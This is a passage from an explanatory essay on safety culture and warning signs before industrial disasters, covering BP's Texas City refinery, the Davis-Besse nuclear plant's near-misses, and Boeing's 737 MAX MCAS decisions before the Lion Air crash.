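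In late 2004 BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut to the 2005 budget. The refinery's manager objected and got less than half of the cut reversed. The refinery had just made its highest profit ever, more than $1 billion.

### Nineteen start-ups

The CSB used five years of data from BP's control system to reconstruct 19 start-ups of the tower, the last of which ended in the explosion. Under the written procedure, operators were supposed to fill the tower to about 6.5 feet. In 15 of the 19 start-ups they filled it beyond the range of the gauge, and in eight they left it there for more than an hour. Only one start-up stayed within the limits for both level and pressure. In two earlier start-ups, both after the beginning of 2003, the pressure rose high enough that the relief valves probably released vapour through the stack.

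The operators kept the liquid level in the tower high because a low level could damage the furnace that heated the liquid, and the level often swung wildly during a start-up. Over the 19 start-ups, the high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours and the low-level alarm for about five. The operators took care to avoid the hazard they knew about, but BP had not told them, in its procedure or its training, how dangerous an overfull tower was. "Complacency" is therefore a poor description of them, though it fits the managers who certified the outdated procedure as complete every year.

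The engineers and supervisors told the CSB that they had not known about the departures from procedure, although they could have looked them up. BP had installed a program to show when equipment ran outside its limits, but nobody had switched on the feature that reported this to managers or entered an upper limit for the level in this tower. None of the first 18 start-ups led to an investigation. Each ended with a working unit, so operators learned that the informal method worked, and the more experienced taught it to the others.

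### A "best ever" injury rate

Texas City's managers judged safety mainly by the recordable injury rate, the number of injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. In July 2004 they told the head of BP's refining and marketing business that the rate was the refinery's "best ever". Three people died at the refinery in 2004, but the rate does not include deaths.

Measures of process safety were getting worse at the same time. Leaks and other losses of containment rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. The share of process-safety tasks that staff completed on time fell from 95% to 79%. The manager in charge of those tasks noted that the share had fallen since BP stopped counting it toward bonuses in 2003. By August, Texas City accounted for more than 90% of the year's process-safety losses across all BP refineries.

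BP therefore had the right data but gave it little weight. Half of the refinery's bonus depended on costs and a tenth on safety, which was measured only by the injury rate. A BP vice-president said executives had considered intervening at Texas City but did not because the injury rate had improved. OSHA made a similar mistake by concentrating its inspections on workplaces with many injuries and rarely carrying out full process-safety inspections.

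Urbain Bruyere, who managed two gas terminals in the early 2000s and later worked on BP's response to the explosion, recognised the habit in himself. In *From Zero Accidents to Safe Sustainable Production* (2021), he recalls talking to his team more about a behavioural safety programme than about the large stocks of gas on site. When the team neared a full year without an injury that made someone miss a day's work, people spent a lot of time arguing about whether an injury counted.

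The injury rate has little to do with process safety, and it can be misleading even about injuries. A target gives people a reason to hide or reclassify injuries. When injuries are few, the rate also varies a lot by chance. A site that averages four injuries a year will have two or fewer in about 24% of years, so a manager who sees the number halve may not have made the site any safer.

Bruyere goes further and claims that variation in the rate is completely random, which is too strong for a large company with hundreds of injuries a year. He also cites work that links very low injury rates to a higher risk of disaster. But some of that work is the official reports on Texas City, and a plant studied because it exploded can't show how injuries and disasters are related in general. It is safer to conclude that the injury rate is a very poor indicator of the risk of an explosion.

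### The survey before the explosion

In late 2004 the refinery's manager hired a consultancy, the Telos Group, to establish what he called the "brutal facts" about safety at the site. Telos surveyed 1,080 employees and interviewed 112 people, including the leadership team and 69 supervisors. It delivered its report in January 2005, about two months before the explosion.

Employees told Telos that managers rewarded production and staying within budget before anything else. They blamed accidents mainly on time pressure, production pressure and understaffing, and many thought that investigations stopped too soon, at operator error. Telos reported "an exceptional degree of fear of catastrophic incidents" and told managers it had never seen such intense worry among those closest to the equipment. Senior contractors described hazards that they did not see at other refineries nearby.

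Workers also thought managers worried too much about seat belts. Telos's explanation was that an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, whereas the results of neglected maintenance might appear years later under someone else. Managers could realistically expect this because Texas City had changed its leaders and structure so often.

The survey had therefore detected the problem, and the refinery's manager accepted the findings and presented them to senior executives in February. The head of health and safety wrote that month that the site was "on the verge of something bigger happening", and a business plan in March included a warning that someone would probably be killed at the refinery within 12 to 18 months. On 17 March, six days before the explosion, the refinery's manager summarised the survey for his supervisors and added that the year's safety performance so far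 might be the best ever.

Two months is too short to repair a large refinery, but BP could have moved the trailers, or postponed the start-up until technicians had fixed the gauge and a pressure valve that managers already knew were faulty. The survey was not linked to decisions of this kind. Telos found that people feared an explosion but did not identify which unit would cause it, and no rule required managers to stop or delay anything in response to such a result.

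The CSB chose its quotations from the survey after the explosion, so they probably make the survey look like a clearer warning than it did at the time. Employees at many plants would complain about budgets if asked. The comparisons with other sites are better evidence because they suggest that the complaints at Texas City were unusual.

### The Baker Panel's comparison of five refineries

On the CSB's recommendation, BP set up an independent panel under James Baker, a former US Secretary of State. Its 11 members included a former head of the US Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, a union safety official and several safety engineers. The BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel (2007), usually known as the Baker Panel, assessed the process-safety culture of all five of BP's US refineries and did not try to explain the explosion.

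The panel sent a questionnaire to the workforce and interviewed refinery staff and corporate managers. It also toured each site, held a public meeting nearby, examined documents, and sent technical consultants to check how the refineries managed process hazards. Such questionnaires usually ask people how far they agree with statements such as "I can stop a job I think is unsafe without getting into trouble." The consultants' findings and the documents help show whether the answers match what happens on site.

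The panel found a very positive, open and trusting environment at the Cherry Point refinery in Washington state, and a generally positive one at Carson in California. It found no such environment at Texas City, Toledo or Whiting, though Texas City and Whiting seemed to be improving. All five refineries had the same owner and executives, so the differences must have had local causes, such as the refinery's managers or habits from before BP bought it.

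Some faults appeared at every site, which suggests that they stemmed from BP's central management. The panel found that people at all five refineries tolerated serious departures from safe practice. Across the group, inspections were overdue and audits kept finding the same problems. The panel also concluded that BP had misread falling injury rates as a sign of good process safety, and that near-misses were probably more common than BP had recorded.

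The CSB and the Baker Panel differ somewhat on BP's spending. The CSB wrote that cost-cutting had left the refinery vulnerable to a catastrophe. The Baker Panel thought BP had not always provided enough money for safety, but it did not have enough information to say whether BP had ever withheld money deliberately. These findings are compatible, because a budget cut can weaken maintenance even if nobody intended it to.

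The method has weaknesses too. The panel members and everyone who filled in the questionnaire knew which refinery had exploded. The explosion could have lowered trust at Texas City or changed how people there judged the past. The panel also met other companies but made no findings about them, so it could not say whether BP was worse than average.

The Toledo refinery, where the panel had seen neither trust nor signs of improvement, had a fatal fire in 2022. The CSB's *Investigation Digest* (2025) links that fire to Texas City. A single fire so long afterwards is only weak evidence that the panel's assessment was predictive, especially since the site's management had changed by then.

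The panel published its questionnaire so that other companies could use it. *The impact of the BP baker report* describes a survey about the panel's work, answered two years later by 384 subscribers to a process-safety mailing list. They knew the report and thought its findings applied well beyond Texas City, but said few organisations had used the questionnaire.

### What each kind of evidence can detect

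An assessor can use several kinds of evidence to judge whether a plant's safety culture is weakening. Each can mislead, so it helps to combine kinds that fail for different reasons.

| Evidence | What it can reveal | How it can mislead | Example from Texas City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaires | What many people think managers value, and how sites differ | People give the answer they think is safe, and an average can hide one bad unit | Employees thought budgets came before safety |
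| Confidential interviews | Why people depart from a rule, and which hazards worry them | The result depends on whom the interviewer meets | Contractors described hazards not found at nearby plants |
| Overdue maintenance and inspections | Whether managers pay for what they say they value | Staff can close a task on paper or move its deadline | Staff had completed a third of the tasks arising from process-safety investigations |
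| Alarms and bypassed protections | How often work goes beyond its limits | Nobody may have set a limit or looked at the data | The high-level alarm was on for more than 50 hours |
| Near-miss reports | Hazards that have not yet hurt anyone | The count depends on people's willingness to report | Three of the eight releases were in no database |
| Decisions where safety and schedule conflicted | Which one managers choose under pressure | People may raise only the objections they expect to win | Staff restarted a unit in 2004 with a thinning pipe, which then caused a $30 million fire |

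Near-miss reports are the hardest of these to interpret because their number depends on both how many near-misses happen and what share of them staff report. Suppose a plant has 100 near-misses in a year and staff report 60% of them. The next year it has 150, but staff report only 30% after a manager punished someone who reported a mistake. Reports fall from 60 to 45 even though near-misses have risen by half. A manager who sees only the reports will think the plant has become safer.

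The two explanations can be told apart by comparing the reports with a record that does not depend on anyone's willingness to speak. Before the final start-up at Texas City, the control system had recorded 14 others in which the level went beyond the gauge's range, and the CSB found that operators had reported none of them. An auditor with access to both sources could have discovered this in 2004 and could easily have guessed the cause, because the refinery's own business plan said that staff were not reporting all incidents "in fear of consequences".

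Records of past conflicts between safety and schedule are the most direct evidence. BP's investigators found such a conflict behind the 2004 fire. Staff had discovered the thinning pipe near the end of a maintenance shutdown, and the investigators described "intimidation to meet schedule and budget". An assessor could list the last 20 occasions when someone asked for a delay on safety grounds and count how many requests were granted. It would be alarming if none were, but even 20 approvals would be less reassuring if staff had learned to ask only when they were sure of approval.

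Such records can also count in a company's favour. Reiman and Rollenhagen (2017), in *Safety Culture*, describe the Onagawa nuclear plant in Japan, which its owner built 14.8 metres above sea level when historical tsunamis in the region averaged about three metres. The company later raised its estimate of the largest tsunami to 9.1 metres and then to 13.6, and made improvements each time. The plant shut down safely in 2011, although it was closer to the earthquake than any other nuclear plant. Onagawa is famous because it survived, so like Texas City it is a case selected by its outcome, but its owner made the expensive choices decades before the earthquake.

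### Whether surveys predict accidents

Questionnaires are the cheapest way to compare many sites, so it matters whether their results predict anything. Most measure safety climate, which is how employees currently see safety at work. Reiman and Rollenhagen describe climate as shallower than culture, which includes assumptions that people may not be aware of and so cannot easily report.

Stephanie Morrow and colleagues (2014) tested a safety culture survey across the US nuclear industry by comparing employees' answers with their plants' performance records. Plants with better answers tended to have better records on several measures. The links were mostly modest, and clearer for performance in the same year than in the following one. One strength of the test is that it covered ordinary plants, not only those that had accidents. But employees may give worse answers because the regulator has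 just criticised their plant, so poor performance could be causing the poor survey results.

A 2010 meta-analysis by Jeremy Beus and colleagues, which combined the results of many studies, suggests that this happens elsewhere. It found that workplaces with a better safety climate had fewer injuries, but that injuries predicted later climate better than climate predicted later injuries. Because the results concern injuries, they do not establish that a climate survey can predict explosions.

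The strongest evidence against relying on safety culture surveys comes from Snorre A, a Norwegian oil and gas platform that had a serious gas blowout in November 2004. Nobody died, but the gas could have ignited under the platform. Stian Antonsen (2009) compared a safety culture survey from before the blowout with what investigators found afterwards. The survey was favourable, but the investigators described poor planning, inadequate risk assessment and failures to follow procedures.

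Hindsight may explain part of the mismatch but probably not all of it, because the survey had asked about some of the practices the investigators criticised. People on the platform may have answered according to what they valued, or regarded their usual shortcuts as good practice. Normalisation of deviance would produce this result, because people who no longer see a departure from the standard can't report it.

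Bruyere, citing Antonsen, claims that nobody has proved that organisations with a good safety culture have fewer accidents. That seems too sweeping given the nuclear results, but those results do not justify relying on a good score. A survey detected serious problems at Texas City, but another missed them at Snorre A, so a bad result should be taken more seriously than a good one.

Even a useful survey will often seem to be wrong. Suppose that one refinery in 100 has a major accident each year, and that 20% of refineries get a poor mark on a survey, including 60% of those about to have an accident. A refinery with a poor mark then has a 3% chance of an accident that year, six times the 0.5% chance of the others. But 97 out of 100 refineries with poor marks will have no major accident that year, and their managers may conclude that the survey was alarmist. The reason to act on a poor mark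 anyway is that checking alarms and overdue repairs costs far less than an explosion.

### The Macondo well

In April 2010, five years after Texas City, gas from BP's Macondo well in the Gulf of Mexico exploded on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig and killed 11 people. BP had hired the rig from Transocean, and the work was more than a month behind schedule and well over budget. Before the blowout, the crew and BP's supervisors on the rig had misread a pressure test that indicated the well was not sealed. Managers from both companies were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made anyone miss a day's work.

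Transocean had already had a warning in December 2009. The crew of one of its North Sea rigs had also completed a pressure test and begun replacing heavy drilling fluid with seawater when oil and gas started to rise through the well. They managed to shut it in time. Transocean prepared a presentation about the near-miss and sent an advisory to its North Sea rigs, but the US national commission on the Macondo disaster found that neither had reached the Deepwater Horizon's crew. Transocean argued that the two events were too different for the lesson to matter, but the commission considered the differences superficial. The North Sea crew had recognised and reported their near-miss, and Transocean had worked out what to learn from it, so the failure was in passing the lesson on to other crews.

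## The Davis-Besse nuclear plant: two near-misses at one reactor

In September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio misread a fault and recovered in time. The lesson never reached the operators at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, who made the same mistake eighteen months later and lost their reactor. That failure to share the lesson contributed to the best-known accident in American nuclear power. Davis-Besse had another near-miss in 2002, when workers found a hole in the reactor's lid, and the plant stayed shut for two years.

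### The stuck valve of 1977

Davis-Besse stands on Lake Erie, about 20 miles east of Toledo. Its reactor, made by Babcock & Wilcox, heats water to about 600°F under enough pressure to keep it liquid. If the pressure climbs too high, a relief valve opens, lets some of the water out and should then close. If it sticks open, operators can stop the leak by closing a second valve, the block valve.

On 24 September 1977, a false signal in a safety system made the pressure rise. The relief valve opened and stayed open because a relay was missing from its control circuit, according to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC).

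As coolant escaped, the pressure fell until some of the remaining water boiled. Operators judged how full the system was by the water level in one tank. The steam pushed water into that tank, so the gauge read high while the reactor was losing water. The operators turned off the emergency pumps too early, but they stopped the leak before it damaged the core.

NRC's *Issue 125*, a later review of safety problems at the plant, explains why a stuck valve is easy to miss. Operators in the control room can see that a signal to close was sent to the valve, but this doesn't prove that the valve closed. After Three Mile Island, plants of this type fitted acoustic monitors to the pipe behind the valve so that operators could check.

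### A warning that stayed with the manufacturer

Bert Dunn, an engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, recognised that operators at other plants could make the same mistake. On 9 February 1978 he wrote to Jim Taylor, the company's licensing manager, to propose a rule for when operators could turn off the emergency pumps. They would wait until a second cooling system had been supplying enough water for ten minutes, or until pressure and temperature were back to normal, rather than rely on the misleading tank level.

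Dunn and a colleague wanted the company to send such guidance to every plant with one of its reactors, but it did not. On 28 March 1979, Three Mile Island, which had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor, lost the supply of water that carries heat away from the reactor system. Its relief valve stuck open, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and the falling water level exposed enough of the core to destroy it.

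John Ahearne, an NRC commissioner, read about the engineers' memos in the newspapers that July. He asked his staff whether the accident would have happened if the agency had received them. Denton (1980) replied in *B&W Analyses of the September 24, 1977 Accident at Davis-Besse* on behalf of the office that regulated reactors. He thought the NRC would have required plants to warn operators against turning the pumps off early, and that a year would have been enough time to avoid much of the damage.

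If the manufacturer or a utility had formally reported the problem, the NRC would have given it high priority. A report from anyone else would have received much lower priority, though Denton thought clear information from any source would probably have been enough if it had arrived a year before the accident. According to a less confident earlier draft in the same file, without the backing of the manufacturer or a utility, the agency would have moved too slowly to prevent the accident or greatly reduce its consequences.

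The NRC already had a report on the 1977 event, dated two weeks after it. Replacing a missing relay is easy but does not stop operators from trusting the wrong gauge. Dunn understood this larger problem but had no authority over the plants, and his analysis had not reached Denton's office at the NRC, which did have that authority.

Denton called his answer highly subjective and admitted that the NRC had paid little attention to operating procedures before the accident. The memos did not cover other errors at Three Mile Island, such as shutting off the backup water supply, so Dunn's warning might have limited the damage without preventing every part of the accident.

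### A hole in the reactor lid

The 2002 near-miss was the most serious safety issue at a US commercial nuclear plant since Three Mile Island, according to *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), an investigation by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress. The reactor's steel lid is 18 feet across and six inches thick, and it weighs 80 tons. Tubes called nozzles pass through it and hold the machinery that moves the control rods. The coolant contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction but can corrode the lid's steel.

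On 7 March 2002, during an inspection, the plant's owner, FirstEnergy, discovered a pineapple-sized cavity in the reactor's lid. Acidic coolant had leaked through cracked nozzles and eaten through the full thickness of the steel. Only a stainless steel lining three-sixteenths of an inch thick held back the coolant. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and showed signs of cracking. If it had burst and the backup systems had failed, the core would probably have melted. The NRC later estimated, with many uncertainties, that the lid could have lasted another two to 13 months.

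The corrosion had gone on for at least four years, and people at the plant had seen its effects.

| Sign | Response |
|---|---|
| Unexplained coolant leakage rose from about 0.06 gallons a minute to as much as 0.8 in 1998 | FirstEnergy repaired a leaking relief valve in 1999. Leakage then stayed at 0.15 to 0.25, and the NRC's limit was 1 |
| Boric acid fouled the building's air coolers, which had seldom needed cleaning before 1998 | Staff cleaned them 28 times by May 2001, as routine maintenance |
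| Boric acid clogged the radiation monitors hundreds of times, and their filters collected rust | NRC inspection reports in 1999 called the problem a "distraction to plant personnel" |
| Photographs from 2000 showed rust-coloured acid on the lid | Two NRC inspectors did not recall them, but said they would have expected FirstEnergy to clean the lid. It did not finish the job, though its records stated that it had |

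The leaking relief valve was a decoy in Turner's sense, because it masked the leak in the lid. After the repair, leakage was still at least twice its old level, but the NRC compared it with the legal limit and saw no significant concern. FirstEnergy later calculated that the nozzle beside the cavity had leaked only 0.025 gallons a minute (36 gallons a day), a fortieth of the limit. A plant could therefore comply with the limit while acid corroded its lid.

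Officials who oversaw the plant told GAO that the lid was "not on the radar screen". The inspectors on site did not know that rust and acid could be signs of a corroding lid. The NRC as an organisation had less excuse, because it had known since at least 1979 that boric acid could corrode reactor parts. In 1987 an industry study found that concentrated acid could remove up to four inches of steel a year, fast enough to get through this lid in 18 months. France had responded to nozzle cracks with intensive inspections, and Japan had replaced its most vulnerable lids before finding any cracks.

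The NRC had also reduced its oversight. Its inspection hours fell by more than a third between 1995 and 2001. In 1999 it closed an office of about 33 people who studied operating experience across the industry, though keeping the office might not have helped, because it had not identified boric acid as an urgent problem. In 2000 the NRC dropped its procedure for inspecting plants' corrosion programmes. Davis-Besse received even fewer inspections and questions because it had a reputation as a good performer.

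Production pressure explains FirstEnergy's conduct better than ignorance does. For more than a decade, mainly because of the cost, the company postponed a modification that would have made the lid easier to inspect. The restart schedule limited how much acid workers could remove during a shutdown.

### The seven-week postponement

Cracks at another plant led FirstEnergy to find the cavity. In spring 2001, workers at Oconee in South Carolina found cracks running around several nozzles. Such a crack could make a nozzle snap and shoot out of the lid. The NRC asked the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait. By then, all six other reactors from Davis-Besse's manufacturer had cracked, leaking nozzles.

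FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor at the end of March 2002. NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down. In late November the company offered to shut down by 16 February and, until then, to run the reactor slightly cooler and assign an operator to start emergency cooling if a nozzle failed. The NRC agreed. One of its officials regarded these measures as "window dressing", and the agency later learned that the operator would have other duties.

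The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a nozzle would fail and cause a serious leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the core:

0.02 × 0.0027 = 0.000054 per year, or about 1 in 18,500

The NRC estimated that the seven extra weeks added a risk of about 1 in 200,000, although a proportional share of the annual figure is closer to 1 in 140,000. NRC officials later disputed that they had used this estimate, but it appears in the explanation they sent FirstEnergy in December 2002.

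The NRC's inspector general, who audits the agency independently, concluded that the postponement was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. The NRC's chairman, Meserve (2003), rejected this on behalf of all the commissioners in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*. He argued that the agency considered costs only after it was satisfied that a plant was safe, and that its experts had agreed unanimously that nozzle cracks raised no significant safety concern before 16 February. He added that the request to plants had always allowed a later date with a good reason, and that the cracks turned out to be within the range the staff had predicted. He described it as "Monday-morning quarterbacking" to criticise the decision because of corrosion that nobody knew about when it was made.

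Meserve was right that the hole does not prove the decision unreasonable, and the accurate crack forecast is good evidence of technical competence, but neither shows that the risk was acceptable. The NRC's guidance for temporarily relaxing its technical rules set the limit on added risk at 1 in 2 million, and the agency's own estimate was ten times that. NRC officials replied that they had allowed much higher risks elsewhere, but they had not recorded their reasons at the time. GAO's consultants also thought that the staff should have anticipated corrosion and that the estimate was probably too uncertain to be of much use.

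There is less evidence about the motive. CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run* reports that FirstEnergy had told the NRC an early shutdown could be costly and cause power shortages. But GAO found no records that supported or refuted the inspector general's claim about cost, partly because the NRC had not documented the meeting where it made the decision. Meserve accepted that the staff should have written down their reasons sooner.

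The inspector general also accused the NRC of requiring absolute proof of danger before shutting down a plant. Meserve denied that a shutdown order needed such proof, but GAO found that the NRC had believed it needed direct proof of a leak, which inspectors could obtain only after a shutdown. The NRC's original request had put the burden of proof on the plants, which had to inspect or justify waiting. During the autumn, much of that burden shifted to those who wanted Davis-Besse to shut down. A similar reversal took place on the eve of the Challenger launch.

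### Two years of repairs and scrutiny

After FirstEnergy found the cavity, it needed the NRC's approval to restart. The shutdown lasted until March 2004 and cost about $640 million, compared with about $60 million for a routine refuelling shutdown. More than half of the $640 million went on replacement electricity. FirstEnergy installed a new lid, replaced the plant's management and revised the programmes that should have caught the corrosion.

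The NRC also made the company assess its safety culture, and concern about the results helped delay the restart. In a November 2003 survey, about 17% of employees and contractors still thought managers cared more about cost and schedule than about resolving safety and quality issues. The NRC approved the restart on condition that outsiders assess the plant's safety culture every year for five years.

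The NRC was slower to change how it oversaw other plants. In 1998 its commissioners had decided to infer the quality of a plant's management from the plant's performance instead of assessing managers directly. This gave no warning at Davis-Besse. The NRC introduced colour-coded ratings in 2000, and the plant received only green, the best rating, until FirstEnergy found the hole.

GAO recommended that the NRC develop a method for spotting early signs of decline, and pointed out that Finland, Britain and other countries already assessed safety culture. The NRC objected that this would draw it into managing the plants. The objection is partly reasonable, since a company might leave judgements about its managers to the regulator. But GAO wanted the NRC to analyse changes in a company's approach to safety, which doesn't require telling managers what to do. The NRC later made safety culture part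 of its regular reactor oversight, and FirstEnergy paid penalties over the corrosion. Safety culture assessments can still miss a great deal, because survey results correlate only modestly with performance at US nuclear plants.

### Why the second near-miss had more effect

The hole found in 2002 was much harder to dismiss than the valve that stuck in 1977. In 1977 the operators had recovered, the reactor was intact and the recorded cause was a missing part. People could recognize that event as a near-disaster only by working out what the same mistake could do elsewhere, as Dunn did. In 2002 anyone could see from a photograph of the cavity how little steel was left.

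The 1978 memos reached the newspapers only after Three Mile Island, but the cavity became public while the plant was still shut. In Ideastream's *Davis-Besse Documentary* (2002), an NRC official called it "unprecedented degradation in a critical barrier". By September 2002, the inspector general and GAO were both investigating the NRC's decision, according to Ideastream's *Regulating the NRC* (2002). The NRC held public meetings near the plant, so both it and FirstEnergy had to explain themselves to local residents.

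The high cost gave other owners a reason to inspect their own reactor lids, though much of it arose because the NRC kept the plant closed. The power to keep it closed probably mattered most. In 28 years the agency had ordered only one operating plant to shut down, after inspectors found control-room staff asleep at Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. To close a running reactor, the NRC had to build a case against its owner, but once a reactor was closed, the owner had to make the case for restarting it and lost money every month it stayed shut.

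Another event at Davis-Besse suggests that visibility and official attention don't guarantee lasting change. In June 1985 the plant lost the water supply to its steam generators. The Union of Concerned Scientists (2005), a campaign group, cites an NRC estimate that the core could have begun to come out of the water within 37 minutes if the operators had not restored the supply. The NRC investigated the event and drew up long-term actions, yet about 13 years later staff there were routinely cleaning boric acid off the air coolers.

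GAO had similar doubts about the 2002 reforms. It thought severe lid corrosion was unlikely to recur soon, because the NRC had ordered better inspections and trained its staff to recognise the signs. But earlier reviews of problems at three other plants had also found gaps in training, communication or the oversight of repairs. GAO found that the NRC still had no reliable way to check whether its reforms had worked.

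## Boeing's 737 MAX: assumptions kept after a near-miss and a crash

Two new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months. Lion Air flight 610 fell into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people aboard, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157. Both times, a sensor gave false readings and automatic software pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control. Boeing's engineers had discussed this kind of fault years earlier and decided that pilots would correct it within seconds.

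The most detailed account of their decisions is the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote it from about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen interviews. Republicans on the committee called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. The emails and minutes the report quotes are better evidence than its conclusions, though the staff chose them knowing about the crashes.

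### Software that relied on one sensor

The MAX is an updated version of an aircraft that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, first certified in 1967. Its engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to compensate.

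A sensor on each side of the fuselage measures the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too high, the wing stalls and loses lift. When MCAS received a high reading, it moved the horizontal stabiliser, a surface at the tail, to push the nose down. But it used only one of the two sensors, so a single faulty sensor could make MCAS push the nose down in normal flight. If the pilots pulled the nose back up, MCAS could activate again. To stop it, they had to flip two cutout switches that removed power from the stabiliser's motor.

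In December 2015 a Boeing engineer asked colleagues whether a single sensor failure could affect MCAS. Such failures were not rare. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites a CNN count of at least 216 reports since 2004 of these sensors failing or needing repair, replacement or adjustment.

### How the assumption entered the safety analysis

Aircraft engineers classify a failure by how bad its effects could be, and the class determines how much protection the design needs. The FAA calls a failure catastrophic if it would probably kill several people, normally with the loss of the aircraft. Whether an MCAS failure was classed as "catastrophic" or the milder "hazardous" depended on how quickly pilots would react.

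Boeing assumed that a false activation of MCAS would look to pilots like a runaway stabiliser, a fault they train for, in which the motor drives the stabiliser towards its limit. FAA guidance presumes that pilots will respond within four seconds. If they did, the aircraft would survive, so Boeing could accept a less severe hazard class and a simpler design. It could also argue that pilots did not need to know about MCAS, because they already knew the procedure.

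Boeing had evidence against the assumption by November 2012. In a simulator test, one of its pilots, helped by good teamwork, dealt with a runaway stabiliser in about four seconds. Another took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. An engineer asked whether Boeing should raise the fault's classification, since some pilots might not recognise it quickly enough. Boeing kept its assumption and recorded the ten-second result in six internal documents between 2015 and 2018. The committee found no sign that Boeing had told the FAA or the airlines about the result, and Boeing said that it did not have to.

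Michael Teal, the MAX's chief project engineer, replied that he had always known a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots did not intervene. That is true of many faults, and one pilot's slow reaction in a simulator doesn't show how often airline crews would fail. But that slow reaction was a good reason to test more pilots, particularly as an international panel of aviation authorities later found no studies to support the FAA's guidance on reaction times.

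The test conditions were also too easy. A faulty sensor sets off several warnings at once, some seemingly unrelated to the stabiliser. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, found that neither Boeing's safety analysis nor its simulator tests had covered how these warnings together would affect pilots.

In March 2016 Boeing gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed, but did not repeat its failure analysis. On a test flight that June, MCAS kept countering a pilot's attempts to adjust the aircraft. An engineer asked what would happen if the sensor data were faulty, and a colleague wrongly answered that MCAS would shut down immediately. Another wrote that he did not think it was a safety matter, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and end up badly out of trim. Participants at a meeting on 22 June decided that Boeing did not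 need to redesign the system to deal with false readings.

Teal had approved the stronger version. He told the committee that at the time he had not known that it used one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken ten seconds to respond.

At NASA, normalisation of deviance developed over years of flights that came back with damage. Boeing's engineers dismissed the MCAS fault before any airline had flown the aircraft, so earlier lucky escapes can't have misled them. They were more like the fuel-depot manager who thought a fire implausible. Once the analysis assumed that pilots would respond quickly, other engineers could follow every procedure and still miss the danger.

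### The cost of simulator training

Boeing launched the MAX to compete with the Airbus A320neo, and promised airlines that pilots of the previous 737 could switch to it without simulator training. In December 2011 it agreed to cut Southwest Airlines' price by at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training. Southwest had 200 firm orders and options on another 191, so such a requirement could have cost Boeing between $200 million and nearly $400 million.

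This goal influenced how Boeing described MCAS. At a June 2013 meeting, employees planned to present it as an addition to an existing system. According to the minutes, there might be "a greater certification and training impact" if they emphasised that it was new. On 30 March 2016, hours after managers had approved the stronger MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the flight crew manual. The FAA officials who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the Lion Air crash. The committee could not tell whether Boeing had coordinated the approval and the request.

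That August the FAA provisionally approved computer-based training, which it expected to take about two hours, with no simulator sessions. Boeing gave its technical pilots an award for their part in the approval.

A Boeing engineer acting for the FAA had agreed to the 2013 plan. The FAA delegates much of its certification work to authorised representatives, who are employees of the manufacturer and check compliance on the agency's behalf. They know the aircraft better than an outside inspector could, but the manufacturer pays them. In a Boeing survey of these representatives in November 2016, 39% of those who answered said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. At least four representatives knew of the ten-second test, and none told the FAA.

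MAX managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the head of the programme called it an "excitement generator". The committee cited the clock as evidence of schedule pressure, but it is less persuasive than the minutes on training, because any large project has deadlines. The minutes connect a commercial aim to a specific decision about what to tell the regulator.

Ed Pierson, a senior supervisor at the MAX factory, emailed his general manager in June 2018 to say that tired staff and schedule pressure were damaging quality, and that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft. By his account, when he later said that the military would halt production over such problems, the manager answered that the military was not a profit-making organisation. Boeing continued to raise output. Pierson's complaint is good evidence of production pressure but doesn't explain the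 crashes, which resulted from false sensor readings and a design that relied on them.

### The flight of 28 October 2018

Indonesian investigators told The Jakarta Post (2018) that the Lion Air aircraft had at least six malfunctions on flights after 26 October. On 28 October, before a flight from Denpasar to Jakarta, a mechanic replaced the left angle-of-attack sensor with a refurbished one, and nobody noticed that it was miscalibrated.

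On the way to Jakarta, the false readings triggered MCAS, which pushed the nose down while the two pilots struggled to hold it up. A third pilot, who happened to be in the cockpit's spare seat, recognised the problem and told them to use the cutout switches. They flew most of the way by adjusting the stabiliser by hand, and landed safely. The investigators thought the crew should have broken off the flight because the aircraft was no longer airworthy, according to Tempo's *Lion Air Not Airworthy on Flight before Crash*.

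In the maintenance log, the captain reported speed and altitude warnings and a pressure-fault light. He did not mention the nose-down movements, the cutout switches or the stick shaker, which had been vibrating the control column to warn of a stall. Engineers in Jakarta checked the aircraft and cleared it. The next morning, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before a different crew lost control. The Indonesian report, as reproduced by the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, lists the incomplete log as a contributing factor because it made the right response harder for the engineers and the second crew.

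The captain could have described what the aircraft did, but he could hardly have named the system responsible, because Boeing had left it out of his manual. He also lacked an alert that was supposed to tell MAX pilots when the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In August 2017 Boeing reported to its supplier that this alert did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, and it planned to correct the fault in 2020. It did not tell the airlines, and the manual it gave Lion Air a year later still described the alert as if it worked, so the captain had reason to think it did. A working alert might have led the crew and the mechanics to the sensor.

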